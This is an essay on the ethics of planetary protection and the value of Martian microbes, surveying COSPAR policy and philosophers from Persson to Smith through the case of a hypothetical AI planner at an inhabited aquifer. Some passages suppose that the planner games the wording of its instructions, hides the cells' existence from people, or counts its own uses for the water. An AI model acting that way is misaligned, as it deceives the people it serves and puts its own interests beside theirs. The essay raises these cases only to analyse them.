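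The obvious remedy is to set a limit for the planet and divide it among the missions. COSPAR's default clause comes close to this, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability "that a planetary body will be contaminated". But the default doesn't apply where there is a more specific figure, as there is for Mars. If it did apply to all missions together, ten landings at the proposed limit would use it up. A fleet of 10,000 would have to reduce the risk of each landing to about 1 in 10 million.

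Early planners considered the total risk of contamination across all missions. Persson recounts that in 1965 Sagan and Coleman wanted a 99.9% probability of completing 1,000 biological experiments on Mars before contamination occurred. Spread over the hundred missions planners then expected, the remaining 0.1% gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 per mission, ten times stricter than the one now proposed.

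### Persson's objection

Better numbers would close some of these gaps, but Persson thinks the underlying values are too narrow. His chapter is about the *axiological* side of planetary protection, the side that concerns values. He argues that even complete knowledge of microbes and spacecraft would not be enough to decide how clean a spacecraft should be, because that depends on what the cleaning is for. Aiming for a risk "as low as possible" doesn't help, since what is possible depends on how much money people will spend on this rather than on other things.

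He reads COSPAR's policy as committed to five claims about value:

- Knowing whether life exists elsewhere is very valuable.
- Understanding that life, if it exists, is very valuable too.
- Alien organisms are valuable as sources of this knowledge.
- They have no other value, or only a negligible amount.
- Life on Earth is very valuable, and nobody may compromise it.

COSPAR never states the fourth claim. Persson infers it from the time limit and from the principle that ignoring a value in a decision in effect denies it. Unlike a description, which can leave things out, a decision either protects alien life after the study period or doesn't. Persson was reading earlier versions of the policy, which protected investigations of "possible extraterrestrial life forms, precursors, and remnants". The 2026 objectives refer only to research into chemical evolution and the origin and evolution of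 life, so they no longer mention alien organisms, even as things to study.

The inference is a little hasty, because an organisation with a narrow job can leave out a value it expects someone else to protect, just as people who write fire regulations leave beauty to the architects. But nobody else writes detailed rules for alien microbes, so COSPAR's omission matters more in practice. The inference would be hard to reject if an AI system treated the policy as its complete list of constraints, because anything missing from the list would then have no effect on the plan.

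Persson argues that the policy doesn't merely apply the Outer Space Treaty, because scientists had drafted the basic approach before the treaty existed. The biologist Joshua Lederberg raised worries about contamination in a 1957 letter to the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1959 an international committee of scientists wrote that sterilisation would be needed only until crews could study Mars. By 1964 COSPAR wanted protection to last until the search for life had been "satisfactorily carried out". The treaty hardly changed COSPAR's recommendations. The Academy has since called the treaty's Article IX ambiguous about whether it protects celestial bodies themselves or the scientific interests of the countries exploring them.

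COSPAR has widened its aims before. In 1982 it added a category for sample-return missions, and with it the protection of the Earth, which has value for reasons unrelated to research. The present policy also protects the Moon from material brought back from other worlds, so that travel between the Earth and the Moon can stay unrestricted.

Persson wants to widen the policy for people's sake rather than the microbes'. He thinks that only beings with feelings have moral status, and that such beings are very unlikely to live elsewhere in the solar system. In his view, future astrobiologists would lose their subject if protection lapsed after a first study, and members of the public may want alien life to go on existing after scientists have finished with it, though he knows of no large survey of how many do. He also warns that companies have no particular reason to protect astrobiology, so a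 policy that serves only astrobiologists will struggle against commercial lobbying.

Persson therefore wants ethicists and people outside universities to help write the rules. NASA's current review shows little sign of this. The fields Cowing lists for the M-FORCE team range from genomics to planetary protection law but do not include ethics.

### The 2010 workshop

COSPAR had already considered a broader basis for protection at a three-day ethics workshop it held at Princeton in June 2010. In *Should we care about other planets?*, Billings traces the workshop to people in the space community who were asking whether policy should protect pristine environments "for their own sake as well as for science".

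The participants proposed to keep the existing rules almost unchanged and put a general statement above them. The statement, reproduced in Rummel (2011), *COSPAR Activities in Planetary Protection 2011*, gives "special ethical status" to all life, on Earth or elsewhere, and calls for "appropriate respect" because life is valuable in itself as well as useful. Non-living things would also deserve respect, according to their usefulness, beauty or other value. A second proposed statement would have made it part of every mission to "consider and appropriately protect potential extraterrestrial life".

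More practically, the participants proposed that COSPAR set up a group to work out the values at stake on different kinds of worlds and how to balance them against other interests, and that it encourage public consultation. They hoped for an eventual international convention that would build on Article IX, with environmental assessments, protected parks on other planets and some means of enforcement.

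In 2011 a resolution on public communication was still awaiting action, and a follow-up workshop on ethical principles was due that year with a budget of 3,000 euros. COSPAR's 2026 policy contains neither the "special ethical status" nor the duty to protect potential alien life. A few smaller steps followed from the workshop, but the stated aims are still science and the safety of the Earth.

Even if COSPAR had adopted the new wording, an AI planner would have learned from it only that the cells in the aquifer matter, not how much they matter or what "appropriate" respect requires when settlers need the water. The participants evidently saw the difficulty, since someone added "How much uncertainty?" in brackets beside a recommendation to investigate further before risking harm under scientific uncertainty.

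### The case for keeping to science

COSPAR has good reasons for its caution. Governments disagree about the moral status of animals on Earth, and they are unlikely to agree quickly about bacteria on Mars. But a state can see that contaminated samples are useless to everyone without settling that question. When COSPAR approved the latest policy, its panel included members from American, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Emirati institutions. ESA's *New restructured COSPAR policy on planetary protection recently published* presents the policy as an example of how agencies and scientists can agree on international guidelines. An ethical preamble might have put some of that agreement at risk without adding anything engineers could test.

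The narrow aim has also protected places where life might exist. NASA ended the Cassini mission by burning up the spacecraft in Saturn's atmosphere so that it could never crash into Enceladus, as *DNA Damage Protection for Enhanced Bacterial Survival Under Simulated Low Earth Orbit* recounts. Any life in that moon's ocean was as safe from Cassini as it would have been under a policy written to protect it.

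Protecting alien life for the sake of science works well during the first search, when the interests of scientists and microbes largely coincide. It works less well once someone has found life, because scientists will want to drill into it and take samples. If they ever learn enough, the scientific reason for protecting it will end. Protecting science is still a good basis for an agreement among states, but it is less suitable as a machine's only instruction, because the machine will still be building after the scientists have finished.

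### Wilderness or construction site

Likavčan, a philosopher at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, describes two ways to think about what comes next. In the *conservationist* view, other worlds are wilderness. Each planet is separate and has its own value, and humans are intruders who should not interfere. He associates this view with proposals for planetary parks and with the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, who would forbid physical or biological harm to any planetary body.

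Likavčan prefers a *constructivist* reading, which treats the solar system as a construction site that has been active for 4.5 billion years. Planets have always exchanged material. Researchers found a piece of Martian rock in Antarctica in 1984, and samples from the asteroid Bennu contain 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses. He argues that humans belong to this process, so they should consider the specific risks and benefits of an action on a particular world rather than start from a general ban.

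The scientific part of this argument proves less than he suggests. Two worlds can receive the same amino acids and still produce unrelated organisms. Rocks travel between planets naturally, but this does not show that it is acceptable for people to carry bacteria between them. Natural causes have driven many species extinct, and few people think this makes it acceptable for humans to do the same.

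He is more convincing when he argues that conservation is a kind of construction. Nature reserves on Earth stay wild because people pass laws and enforce them. Someone would likewise have to keep every later well, road and waste pipe away from the aquifer for as long as the settlement lasted, so an AI planner could not protect it just by ruling out one site.

Likavčan accepts strong practical reasons to protect native life so that scientists can find it. Both readings would therefore require sterile drills at the aquifer. They differ once biologists have studied the cells and the settlers still want the water. A conservationist would keep the aquifer closed, while a constructivist would compare the risks and benefits of opening it. Likavčan allows that interventions which enrich life in the solar system may sometimes outweigh conservation. An AI system making that comparison would need to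 know what the cells are worth.

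## Arguments that microbial life has value in itself

The simplest argument that microbes are worth something in themselves is a thought experiment. In *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks readers to picture a distant planet that nobody will ever interact with. Would it be better for that planet to be sterile rock or to have simple life? The argument runs:

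1. A universe with one planet of simple life is better than a universe with one sterile planet.
2. Nobody will ever use, study or see either planet, so the difference can't lie in its usefulness.
3. Therefore simple life has value in itself.

He adds that if there is life under Europa's ice, destroying it would make the universe worse.

Premise 2 is true by stipulation, so the argument depends on premise 1, and Schwitzgebel admits that he isn't sure how to defend it except by inviting people to reflect. Garret Merriam, who commented on the post, disagreed with the premise after reflecting on it. He sees no value in microbes that will never evolve into conscious beings or meet any, because he thinks things are valuable only to someone or for someone. Schwitzgebel replies that value is what well-informed, intelligent and social reasoners would converge on after long reflection, and he expects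 them to value complex systems. Nobody can run that test, so the disagreement remains mostly unresolved.

Schwitzgebel's intuition comes from comparing a living planet with a dead one, so it supports only the claim that life on a planet has value. Each individual cell could still be worth nothing. The intuition also concerns intrinsic value rather than moral status.

In *Advancing the case for microbial conservation*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell and his co-author Jones (2009) imagine a walker on Earth who comes across a beautifully layered microbial mat, a sheet of microbes growing together. Some people would walk around it. In *The Ethics of Biocontamination*, the philosopher Tony Milligan (2021) discusses a harsher version in which someone kicks through the mat for no reason. He supposes that it is the only mat of its kind and that scientists have already learned all they can from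 it. He thinks the kick is still wrong because it harms the mat.

The apparent wrongness of kicking a microbial mat might instead lie in the kicker's character, since people also dislike seeing someone stamp on a sandcastle. Mats are also pretty, which may influence the reaction. The cells in the aquifer would look like slightly cloudy water, so a fairer test is whether it seems wrong to pour that water away.

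### A good of its own

Environmental ethicists have developed these intuitions into theories, though seldom with microbes in mind. Persson (2012), in *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, considers how four theories of moral status would apply to life beyond Earth. Theories that limit moral status to human beings, or to beings with feelings, exclude microbes. *Biocentrism* gives moral status to every living thing, and *ecocentrism* holds that wholes such as species, ecosystems and biospheres have value in themselves. Only the last two would protect Martian microbes directly, and Persson rejects both.

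The best-known biocentrist is the philosopher Paul Taylor, who describes each organism as a "centre of life" that pursues its own good. His position comes to this:

1. Every organism, conscious or not, has a good of its own, which others can promote or damage.
2. Anything with a good of its own has moral status.
3. Bacteria are organisms.
4. Therefore bacteria have moral status.

Cockell supports premise 1 with examples of microbial behaviour. Microbes reproduce, colonies grow in preferred directions, and many species swim towards nutrients and away from damaging chemicals (quoted in Randolph and McKay, 2011, *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life*). *The Value of Microorganisms* (Cockell, 2005) calls this property conation, roughly meaning striving.

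Some people object that a being cannot be harmed by something it is never aware of. Milligan answers that a secret affair damages the life of a partner who never finds out, and that a fire can harm a tree. He concedes that the partner is a conscious being, so his argument depends mostly on the example of the tree.

Premise 2 is weaker. Persson argues that an organism may grow or move in a certain direction without the outcome mattering to it. He also thinks ethics deals with actions that affect others in ways that matter to them. If so, ethics does not cover a swimming bacterium.

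The premise may also be too broad. When one commenter suggested goals as the basis of moral status, Schwitzgebel asked whether a self-driving car or a computer virus has goals. The drilling robots at the aquifer might have them too, since they presumably return to their chargers and avoid steep slopes. A biocentrist could reply that engineers gave the robots their goals while natural selection gave the cells theirs, but it isn't obvious why that difference should matter.

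The theologian Ted Peters distrusts any attempt to read values off nature in this way. Peters (2018), in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, examines several kinds of responsibility ethics and finds that they commit the naturalistic fallacy, because they "ask nature to define the good". He grounds the value of life differently:

1. Life, and only life, can experience and appreciate the good.
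2. Whatever can do this has intrinsic value.
3. Therefore living creatures have intrinsic value, on Earth and elsewhere.

Premise 2 is implicit, but the argument seems to need it. Premise 1, however, is true of some living things and probably false of microbes. Only mammals write novels, but it doesn't follow that every mammal does. Peters could instead argue that life as a whole has this value, because only life produces beings who appreciate anything. A Martian lineage would then have value because of what it might become.

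Cockell (2016), in *The Ethical Status of Microbial Life on Earth and Elsewhere*, similarly appeals to the future, arguing that microbes have intrinsic value partly because they can evolve into complex life. The cells in the aquifer may have had billions of years to do so, but they have not. Also, valuing them for their possible descendants is hard to distinguish from valuing them as a means to something else.

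### How much a cell could count

If Taylor's argument succeeds, it establishes that a bacterium counts morally, but not how much. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster separated these questions in 1978, calling the first moral considerability and the second moral significance. *Looking through the microscope* (Wienhues, 2022) explains why microbes make the second question so difficult.

If all organisms count equally, bacteria will win every decision because there are so many of them. If a bacterium counts for almost nothing, as the biocentrist Robin Attfield holds, its moral status may never change a decision. But even tiny weights add up when there are enough cells. Suppose that a millilitre of brine contains a million cells and the AI system's designers give each cell a trillionth of the weight of a person. A cubic metre contains a trillion cells, so every cubic metre the pumps sterilised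 would count as a human death. If the designers made the weight a thousand times smaller, sterilising a thousand cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool, would still count as a human death.

John Nolt, another philosopher whom Wienhues discusses, avoids this by denying that the welfare of sentient and non-sentient beings belongs on one scale. On his view, no number of bacteria outweighs a healthy human. Wienhues goes further and doubts that anyone can rank different forms of life at all, even as equals. She would consider their particular needs and our relationship with them. This seems more sensible than counting a microbe as a trillionth of a person, but it gives a planner no ratio for weighing cells against people.

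Cockell thinks that each microbe has intrinsic value, but in *Planetary protection – A microbial ethics approach* (2005) he says that an ethic for individual microbes "can only be theoretical", because people cannot eat, wash or sit down without killing them. His practical ethic therefore protects communities and ecosystems rather than individual microbes. He accepts that crews will contaminate Mars and thinks local contamination may sometimes be acceptable, unless it would destroy a microbial ecosystem.

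Persson objects that "ought" implies "can", so a principle nobody can follow isn't an ethical principle. Wienhues replies that needing to harm something doesn't show that it has no moral status. She is right about the logic, and a theoretical value can still affect a choice. If two pumps cost the same and one killed fewer cells, the system would have a reason to choose that one. But the reason is very slight, and it applies equally to pumps on Earth.

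### Species, ecosystems and formations

Ecocentrists start with the wholes that Cockell ends up protecting. One common argument extends the case for organisms:

1. Species and ecosystems maintain themselves, mark themselves off from their surroundings and pursue goals, much as organisms do.
2. These properties give organisms their moral status.
3. Therefore species and ecosystems have moral status too.

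Anyone who doubted that things can matter to a bacterium will also doubt premise 2 here, and Persson finds it even harder to see how anything could matter to an ecosystem. Premise 1 is also controversial, because a species doesn't obviously pursue anything beyond what its members do. Microbes also exchange genes readily, which makes it hard to say where one species ends. Cockell and Jones therefore suggest that conserving microbial diversity often means conserving an ecosystem's shared pool of genes.

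The main practical advantage of ecocentrism is that it allows people to kill individual microbes freely as long as the species or ecosystem survives. Critics worry that the same reasoning might justify sacrificing animals, or even people, for the good of a species. The philosopher Tom Regan called this "environmental fascism".

Ecocentrists also disagree widely about other planets. Persson finds that their theories range from protecting lifeless worlds to excluding alien life altogether. The exclusion comes from the *land ethic*, a version of ecocentrism that bases moral concern on kinship and membership of one ecological community. All life on Earth is related, but Martian life that arose independently would not be related to it.

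Holmes Rolston, an environmental philosopher who wrote in 1986 about preserving natural value in the solar system, is at the other extreme. He thinks that planets have an integrity worth respecting. Milligan explains that, on this view, a structure such as the volcano Olympus Mons is valuable for its form, the unique past that produced it, and what it adds to the diversity of things. Rolston could therefore object to draining the aquifer even if it were sterile.

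Rolston's reasoning is attractive for Olympus Mons, but every pebble on Mars also has a structure and a past, and nobody can treasure them all. The argument therefore needs a further standard for deciding which places are special. Native life would meet almost any such standard, so the argument for protecting the aquifer is stronger than the one for protecting lifeless ground.

### The claims of a second genesis

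The NASA astrobiologist Christopher McKay cares particularly about a *second genesis*, life that arose independently of life on Earth. He and the ethicist Richard Randolph propose that the goal of space exploration should be to protect and expand the richness and diversity of life. Randolph and McKay give all organisms intrinsic value because they share life with humans. From there the case for a second genesis is short:

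1. People should protect and expand the richness and diversity of life.
2. Life with a separate origin would add more to that diversity than any new branch of Earth's family tree.
3. Therefore people have especially strong reason to let it survive and flourish.

For premise 1, they point out that nearly every religion and most secular philosophies value life. This is true, but those who shaped these traditions mostly had people and animals in mind, and their agreement may not extend to bacteria.

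Randolph and McKay also propose a "cosmic Golden Rule". If a vastly superior species visited Earth, people would want it to leave room for earthly life to flourish, so people should treat simpler life elsewhere in the same way. They use Confucius' version of the rule, which forbids imposing on others what you would not choose for yourself. But people dread such visitors because people have plans and attachments to lose. Applying the rule to a microbe means imagining yourself in its place, and a microbe has no mind with which to choose anything.

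Their second version imagines the visitors arriving billions of years ago, when life on Earth was just beginning. Most people are glad that nothing wiped out their microbial ancestors. But they are glad because of what the microbes led to, so this version again supports the argument from potential and doesn't show that the microbes mattered in themselves.

The proposal is more useful as a procedure. If life were found in a Martian cave, Randolph and McKay would require biologists to study it without contact at first, to learn what the organisms need. Explorers could then take proportionate samples, as long as this didn't threaten the long-term survival of the species or the ecosystem.

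Turgeon's *Microbes, Morals, and Mars*, a profile of McKay, reports that McKay would ideally leave alien ecosystems to evolve by themselves, and that he thinks any human involvement should foster their development. Fostering an ecosystem is much more demanding than leaving it alone. An AI system can leave the microbes in an aquifer alone by not drilling into it, and then has nothing more to do. If it had to help them flourish, it might decide to heat half the planet, and it would first need to know whether warmth would help those microbes or merely favour different ones.

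### The similarity problem

All these arguments face an awkward fact about life on Earth. People kill microbes by the billion when they clean a kitchen or take antibiotics, and almost nobody feels guilty. Milligan calls this the similarity problem, or "the parallel case". It consists of three plausible claims that together imply something many people reject:

1. It is fine to kill Earth microbes for fairly minor human purposes.
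2. Martian microbes might be very similar to Earth microbes.
3. Things that are alike in themselves have the same value in themselves.

If Martian microbes had only the same value as microbes on Earth, it would be acceptable to kill them for fairly minor purposes too. Space agencies already treat the two differently when they sterilise spacecraft, killing microbes from Earth to avoid contaminating Mars.

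A few people reject claim 1. The Jain tradition extends care to the smallest living things. Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and physician who drew on it, held that all life has equal value, though he accepted that people have to kill. Milligan thinks human beings are psychologically incapable of valuing all life equally. Doing so would also give the Martian cells no more protection than the bacteria in a sink.

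**Necessity.** Others say that killing microbes on Earth is different because people have no choice. Randolph and McKay distinguish the "mandatory" killing that human life requires from the "discretionary" killing that explorers would do on other worlds, since nobody has to go there. Wienhues considers a related comparison with self-defence. It fits an infection reasonably well, but she notes that hand-washing also kills harmless microbes, and that the conflict with germs never ends. People also kill microbes when they bake bread and brew beer, which isn't self-defence, so necessity explains only part of the killing they do without guilt.

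Biocentrists who allow killing in self-defence usually require reasonable care beforehand to avoid having to kill. Wienhues gives the example of a traveller who goes to the North Pole to pet a polar bear and then has to fight it off. The same requirement applies to the aquifer. While the settlers are still on Earth, killing the cells is optional. Once a town depends on the pumps, turning them off could kill people, so killing the cells becomes necessary. The planner decides whether that situation ever arises, so it can't use the settlers' future need for water as an excuse. This would also be true if the cells were distantly related to Earth bacteria, because their ancestry doesn't affect whether killing them is necessary.

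**The whole biosphere.** A better reply is that draining the aquifer might end all life on Mars, so it should be compared to sterilising the Earth, which nobody considers a minor matter. Killing a billion bacteria in a sink leaves their species, and life on Earth, almost exactly as they were. Milligan agrees that concern for microbes should be about aggregates, and thinks it may justify saying "Don't mine there" but hardly "Don't mine anywhere".

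The reply works best when the aggregate it protects is a whole biosphere. Many people would gladly eradicate a species of disease-causing bacterium, so it seems a species can sometimes be sacrificed. Wienhues also challenges the reply by asking why individual microbes should matter so little when nobody would accept that for individual humans. The natural answer is that humans have experiences and bacteria don't, but a biocentrist can't easily give that answer.

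On this reply, a Martian microbe related to Earth life would get full protection if it belonged to the only biosphere on Mars. The number of inhabited aquifers would matter far more than the microbe's ancestry. If the same cells lived in a thousand other places, the settlement could probably use this aquifer.

**Rarity.** Another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that alien microbes would be precious simply because they were rare. People would treasure the first example of alien life and care much less about the thousandth planet covered in microbes. This would also explain why taking a few cells as samples seems harmless. Schwitzgebel accepts that rarity explains part of the microbes' value but doubts that it explains all of it. Milligan, too, thinks the reasons for protection would be stronger if life turned out to be very rare in the universe.

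Rarity can't be the source of microbial life's value. A disease isn't valuable because it is rare, and a unique pattern of scratches doesn't make a pebble valuable. Rarity seems to increase the value of things that people already have another reason to care about.

Valuing microbial life for its rarity would have odd results in a system that explores at scale. Each inhabited world the system found would reduce the protection given to all the others, and destroying some would increase the protection given to the rest. Martian microbes related to Earth life would count as rare if the system classified them as the only population of Martian life, but as common if it classified them as another branch of the tree of life that includes *E. coli*.

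McKay's emphasis on a second genesis, an origin of life independent of Earth's, gives the clearest reason to value Martian microbes differently from those on Earth. If the Martian cells arose separately, destroying their population would destroy life with its own origin, which killing a few billion Earth bacteria would not do, even if the cells looked alike under a microscope.

The distinction disappears if the cells are related to Earth life, which is possible because Mars and Earth have exchanged rocks. McKay would still respect related life, but according to Turgeon, contamination might then be less of a problem and human activity might need fewer restrictions. Persson agrees that a shared origin would reduce the cells' value, though he thinks relatives that evolved in such a different environment would regain some of it. Under the land ethic, related cells would tend to have more value,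 because kinship is part of what brings a creature into the moral community.

It is unclear why a cell's ancestry billions of years ago should affect its value in itself. The better explanation is probably that a universe where life began twice is more valuable than one where it began once. If so, the lineage is valuable, and each cell matters only as a member of it.

### Value as reasons for action

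Milligan tries to dissolve the problem by rejecting claim 3. He thinks philosophers have treated intrinsic value as a kind of "hidden inner gold", a property that two similar things must have in equal amounts. On his account, saying that something has intrinsic value is shorthand for saying that people have reasons beyond their own interests to act and respond towards it in certain ways. These reasons vary with circumstances, so people can have reason to treat two identical cells differently.

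He compares this with love. If a machine took his wife apart and assembled an exact copy elsewhere, he would want the woman he met in his teens. He would also rather see an original Titian than a perfect duplicate. History matters in both cases, and Martian microbes have a different history from those on a chopping board. He would argue for sparing them partly because they are the only life native to the planet, have a separate origin, and have been there for billions of years. None of these reasons is conclusive, and he expects people to weigh them against other considerations.

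A sceptic could say that this makes double standards too easy, since people have long found reasons why their own group's history entitles it to better treatment. But Milligan requires the justification to be intelligible to others and not to rest on simple human self-interest or fantasies about human destiny. He also holds that someone can fail to see a value that is there. In one of his examples, a boy who gathers stranded starfish to sell for pennies sees less of what they are than a boy who throws them back into the sea. Still, his account relies on the responses of suitably sensitive people. Merriam, who doesn't respond to the lifeless-planet case as Schwitzgebel does, would want to know who decides which people are suitable.

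The account works best for a microbe related to life on Earth. One of the reasons on Milligan's list, separate origin, would not apply to such a microbe, but the others would. It would therefore get somewhat weaker protection rather than none, which seems about right.

The similarity problem is serious for views that give single cells value in themselves, because a Martian cell would have the same claim as an Earth cell, and people already ignore that claim on Earth. It is a much weaker objection to views that value a biosphere, a lineage or a unique history.

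### What the system would protect

The AI system at the aquifer would have to protect quite different things depending on which of these views it followed. A system that took its instructions too literally could also satisfy most of these views in ways their defenders would hate.

| What it protects | What it would do | A plan that follows the wording and misses the point |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell (Taylor, Attfield, Peters) | Kill as few cells as possible, at a cost set by the weight of a cell | Breed replacement cells in tanks |
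| The lineage (McKay) | Keep the Martian line alive, with most care for a second genesis | Store a living culture in a laboratory and drain the aquifer |
| The ecosystem (Cockell, most ecocentrists) | Preserve the brine and its community, and accept limited losses of cells | Keep every species present while the community stops functioning |
| The planet and its formations (Rolston) | Leave the aquifer as it is, and perhaps many lifeless places too | Preserve the famous landmarks and dig up everything else |

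The plan for the lineage is close to ordinary practice, since biologists already keep microbial strains in culture collections, though Cockell and Jones also want to protect them in the wild. Their paper also gives an example of how the plan for the ecosystem could go wrong. In a lake in southern Germany, a hormone given to cattle reduced the microbes' enzyme activity without changing the make-up of the community. A system that monitored the aquifer only by sequencing DNA could miss such damage.

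Protecting one end of the aquifer might also fail because different microbes could live in the rest of it. On the cliffs of the Niagara Escarpment in Canada, microbes are so unevenly spread that researchers concluded that conserving their diversity would require protecting large areas. The system would need to map the living community before it could draw a boundary.

Most of these views favour the second-best site if the settlement can survive there. The exceptions are weak forms of biocentrism, which give each cell a tiny weight that might not justify the extra expense, and the land ethic, which gives independent Martian life no protection. Even Milligan would not ask a person to die to save a second genesis, though he might admire someone who did. That conflict does not yet arise at the aquifer, because nobody's life depends on the water.

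## Arguments that microbes matter only through other things

Someone who rejects every argument for the intrinsic value of microbes can still oppose pumping the aquifer. They might, for example, value the research that the cells make possible, or think that wiping them out would reflect badly on a person's character. Such reasons can be strong, but they depend on facts that may change, so it matters how long they protect the microbes as well as how strongly.

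### If microbes cannot feel

*Sentientism* is the view that only beings able to feel have moral status. The philosopher Peter Singer made the underlying argument familiar in his defence of animals:

1. A being has moral status only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it can feel.
3. Microbes cannot feel.
4. Therefore microbes have no moral status.

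Biocentrists reject premise 2 because they think a burst membrane is bad for a bacterium even if the bacterium feels nothing. Sentientists usually reply that rust is bad for a car in much the same sense, and nobody has moral duties to a car.

Premise 3 seems safe for bacteria on Earth and a little less safe for cells that nobody has studied. In a classroom exercise from Arizona Astrobiology Center's *Astrobiology Discussion Scenarios* (2026), companies argue that saving the Earth outweighs protecting some alien microbes, while scientists "are not 100% sure the organisms can feel anything". Students have to decide whether that uncertainty matters. It probably does at first, because if one cell in the aquifer can feel, presumably they all can, so the planner faces a small chance of harming trillions of beings at once. But the planner can look for evidence before it pumps, for example by checking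 whether anything in the cells does what nerves do in animals. If it finds nothing, sentientists have little reason left to worry about the cells themselves.

People who think microbes don't matter in themselves can still want to protect them for the sake of others. Beck (2018), in *Environmental Ethics for the Red Planet*, explains that on a human-centred view Martian life has only instrumental value. A sentientist would count what every feeling being stands to lose, including biologists' discoveries and the pleasure many people would take in knowing that Mars has life. This protects a Martian aquifer containing microbes for as long as enough people care about it.

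This argument also has a loophole if only felt losses count, because a planner could avoid most of them by never telling anyone about the cells. Sentientists who think people can lose something without noticing would object, but the designers would have to write that view into the system's instructions.

### Kelly Smith's priority for reasoning beings

The philosopher Kelly Smith sets a stricter test for intrinsic value than the ability to feel. *Manifest Complexity* (Smith 2014) starts from the old idea that reason gives a being intrinsic value, because ethics consists of rules and only a reasoning being can understand a rule. Smith thinks that reason, flexible social life and culture tend to evolve together. Animals that are good at solving problems, such as primates and crows, mostly live in groups, and dolphins' brains grew sharply relative to their bodies at about the time dolphins became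 social. His test is therefore whether a being has all three.

Humans pass the test, as would any aliens able to build radio telescopes. Dogs and other animals that can take part in a society of reasoning beings have some intrinsic value. Microbes have none, and reasoning beings may use them as means to their own ends.

Smith argues that every creature capable of ethics would agree with this ranking, which he thinks is about as close to objectivity as ethics can get. Their agreement would give the ranking only limited support, because they may all be favouring their own kind. Smith accepts that it would not prove the ranking true.

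His theory protects microbes more than one might expect, because it allows people to use them only in the way that is best for reasoning species as a whole. A company could not wipe out Martian bacteria for profit if humanity had more to gain from studying them. At the aquifer, the planner would have to consider everyone on Earth as well as the settlers.

Smith writes in a footnote that truly intelligent machines would probably be the moral equals of humans. An AI planner that accepted his theory, and judged itself intelligent enough, could therefore count its own uses for the water, such as cooling its computers, alongside the settlers' needs.

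In an article for The Conversation, Smith criticises what he calls "Mariomania". His main targets are Sagan, who wrote that if there is life on Mars "we should do nothing with Mars", and McKay, who has claimed that Martian life has rights. Smith imagines that biologists have answered their most pressing questions about some Martian microbes, and that transforming or mining the planet would destroy the microbes but greatly benefit humanity. He argues that people have a clear duty to serve human interests, while the microbes have much less moral value, if any. He thinks people should look for a compromise but favour humans if none exists, and that refusing to do so might be immoral. He adds that a strict ban on harming the microbes would probably rule out exploring Mars at all, since every mission risks contamination.

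Smith also suspects that some appeals to intrinsic value are actually appeals to usefulness. Sagan's next sentence calls an independent biology "a treasure beyond assessing", and a treasure is normally valuable to somebody. Cockell's argument that microbes deserve special status, partly because all food chains depend on them, drew a similar complaint when Smith surveyed philosophers through a blog. One commenter on Daily Nous' *The Prime Directive & Microbes* replied that carbon and oxygen would then have intrinsic worth too. This seems right, and no human food chain depends on Martian microbes anyway.

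These criticisms count against the view that microbes are the equals of humans, or that their interests override everything else, but they don't show that microbes have no value in themselves. Smith's imagined case is also very different from the aquifer, where nobody has studied the cells yet and the settlers could live somewhere else. For early dealings with Mars he wants "a strong precautionary principle", because the microbes would be immensely valuable to science. He would presumably stop the drill for now and reconsider once biologists had answered the main questions.

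### What science would lose

The philosopher J. S. Johnson-Schwartz, writing as Schwartz (2012), makes the scientific case in more detail in *On the Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*. If terraforming destroyed native life, scientists would lose advances in biology and medicine that nobody can predict. Terraforming should therefore wait at least until scientists have a "deep understanding" of the planet. Schwartz thinks the threat of human extinction would override this requirement, but finds it unclear what else would.

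The scientific case for protection also covers places without life. Schwartz (2018), in *Where no planetary protection policy has gone before*, criticizes the "life bias" of people who count a reason for protection as ethical only if it involves concern for alien life itself. Schwartz considers a geologist's reasons for protecting a site just as ethical. Schwartz (2019), in *Mars*, adds that settlement would probably frustrate research on the planet's climate as well as its habitability. Munévar, in *Science and Ethics in the Exploration of Mars*, argues that Martian life would help people understand life on Earth, so explorers should disturb the planet as little as possible until their research is far advanced.

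Martian microbes would be most valuable as evidence of how common life is. *Prerequisites to Human Activity on Mars* (McKay, 2019) lists whether Mars had a second genesis, an origin of life separate from Earth's, among the fundamental questions on which human activity there depends. Life on Earth is poor evidence of how often life begins, because nobody would be here to ask if it had not begun. Evidence of a separate origin on Mars would not have this bias.

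Finding a separate origin of life on Mars could be strong evidence that life is common. Suppose scientists think it equally likely that life begins on half of all suitable planets or on only one in a million, and that Mars was once suitable. A separate origin there is 500,000 times more probable under the first hypothesis, so finding one would change the odds from even to 500,000 to 1 in favour of common life. Finding that life never began there would shift them only to about 2 to 1 in favour of rare life. Real scientists would consider many rates in between, so the shift would be smaller. If Martian cells turned out to be related to Earth life, they would be much weaker evidence that life is common, because life might have begun only once and then travelled between the planets.

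Only a few other worlds within reach could provide such evidence, so draining the aquifer before anyone had tested the cells would be a terrible waste. But if the cells' chemistry was very different from that of Earth life, biologists might need only a few samples to establish a separate origin, and the result would remain known even if the aquifer was later drained. The most exciting discovery could therefore be one of the first to stop giving people a reason to protect the microbes.

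### Can a record replace a biosphere?

Suppose the planner waits 50 years while biologists freeze samples, read the cells' genetic material, keep cultures alive and map the aquifer. The planner then reports that the record is complete and asks to start pumping.

Stoner (2022), in *The Ethics of Terraforming*, would dispute that the record is complete. He imagines scientists who find an island of living dinosaurs and kill them all to get specimens for dissection. Even leaving aside the animals' welfare, this would be a scandal, because scientists could have learned many things from a living population that they cannot learn from the specimens. Stoner concludes that researchers should not study an object in a way that makes other legitimate research on it impossible, including research that nobody has thought of yet.

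Freezing can keep many microbes alive, but stored samples may not preserve everything biologists could learn from a living population. Biologists still cannot grow most of Earth's microbes in the laboratory, and those they can grow tend to adapt to conditions there. A genetic sequence is useful only to someone who knows how cells read it, and if alien life had a separate origin from Earth's, biologists would have to work that out from living cells. Some microbes deep under Earth's seabed are thought to divide only once in centuries, so a 50-year study of similar cells on Mars might miss most of their life cycle.

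Nobody can be sure that a record is complete, either. Schwartz quotes the geographer Alan Marshall, who pointed out that even after breaking open a million Martian rocks, nobody could be certain that the planet was lifeless. A million measurements of the aquifer could likewise miss something. Even a simulation that looked perfect might contain mistakes that could be found only by comparing it with the original, which the planner would have destroyed.

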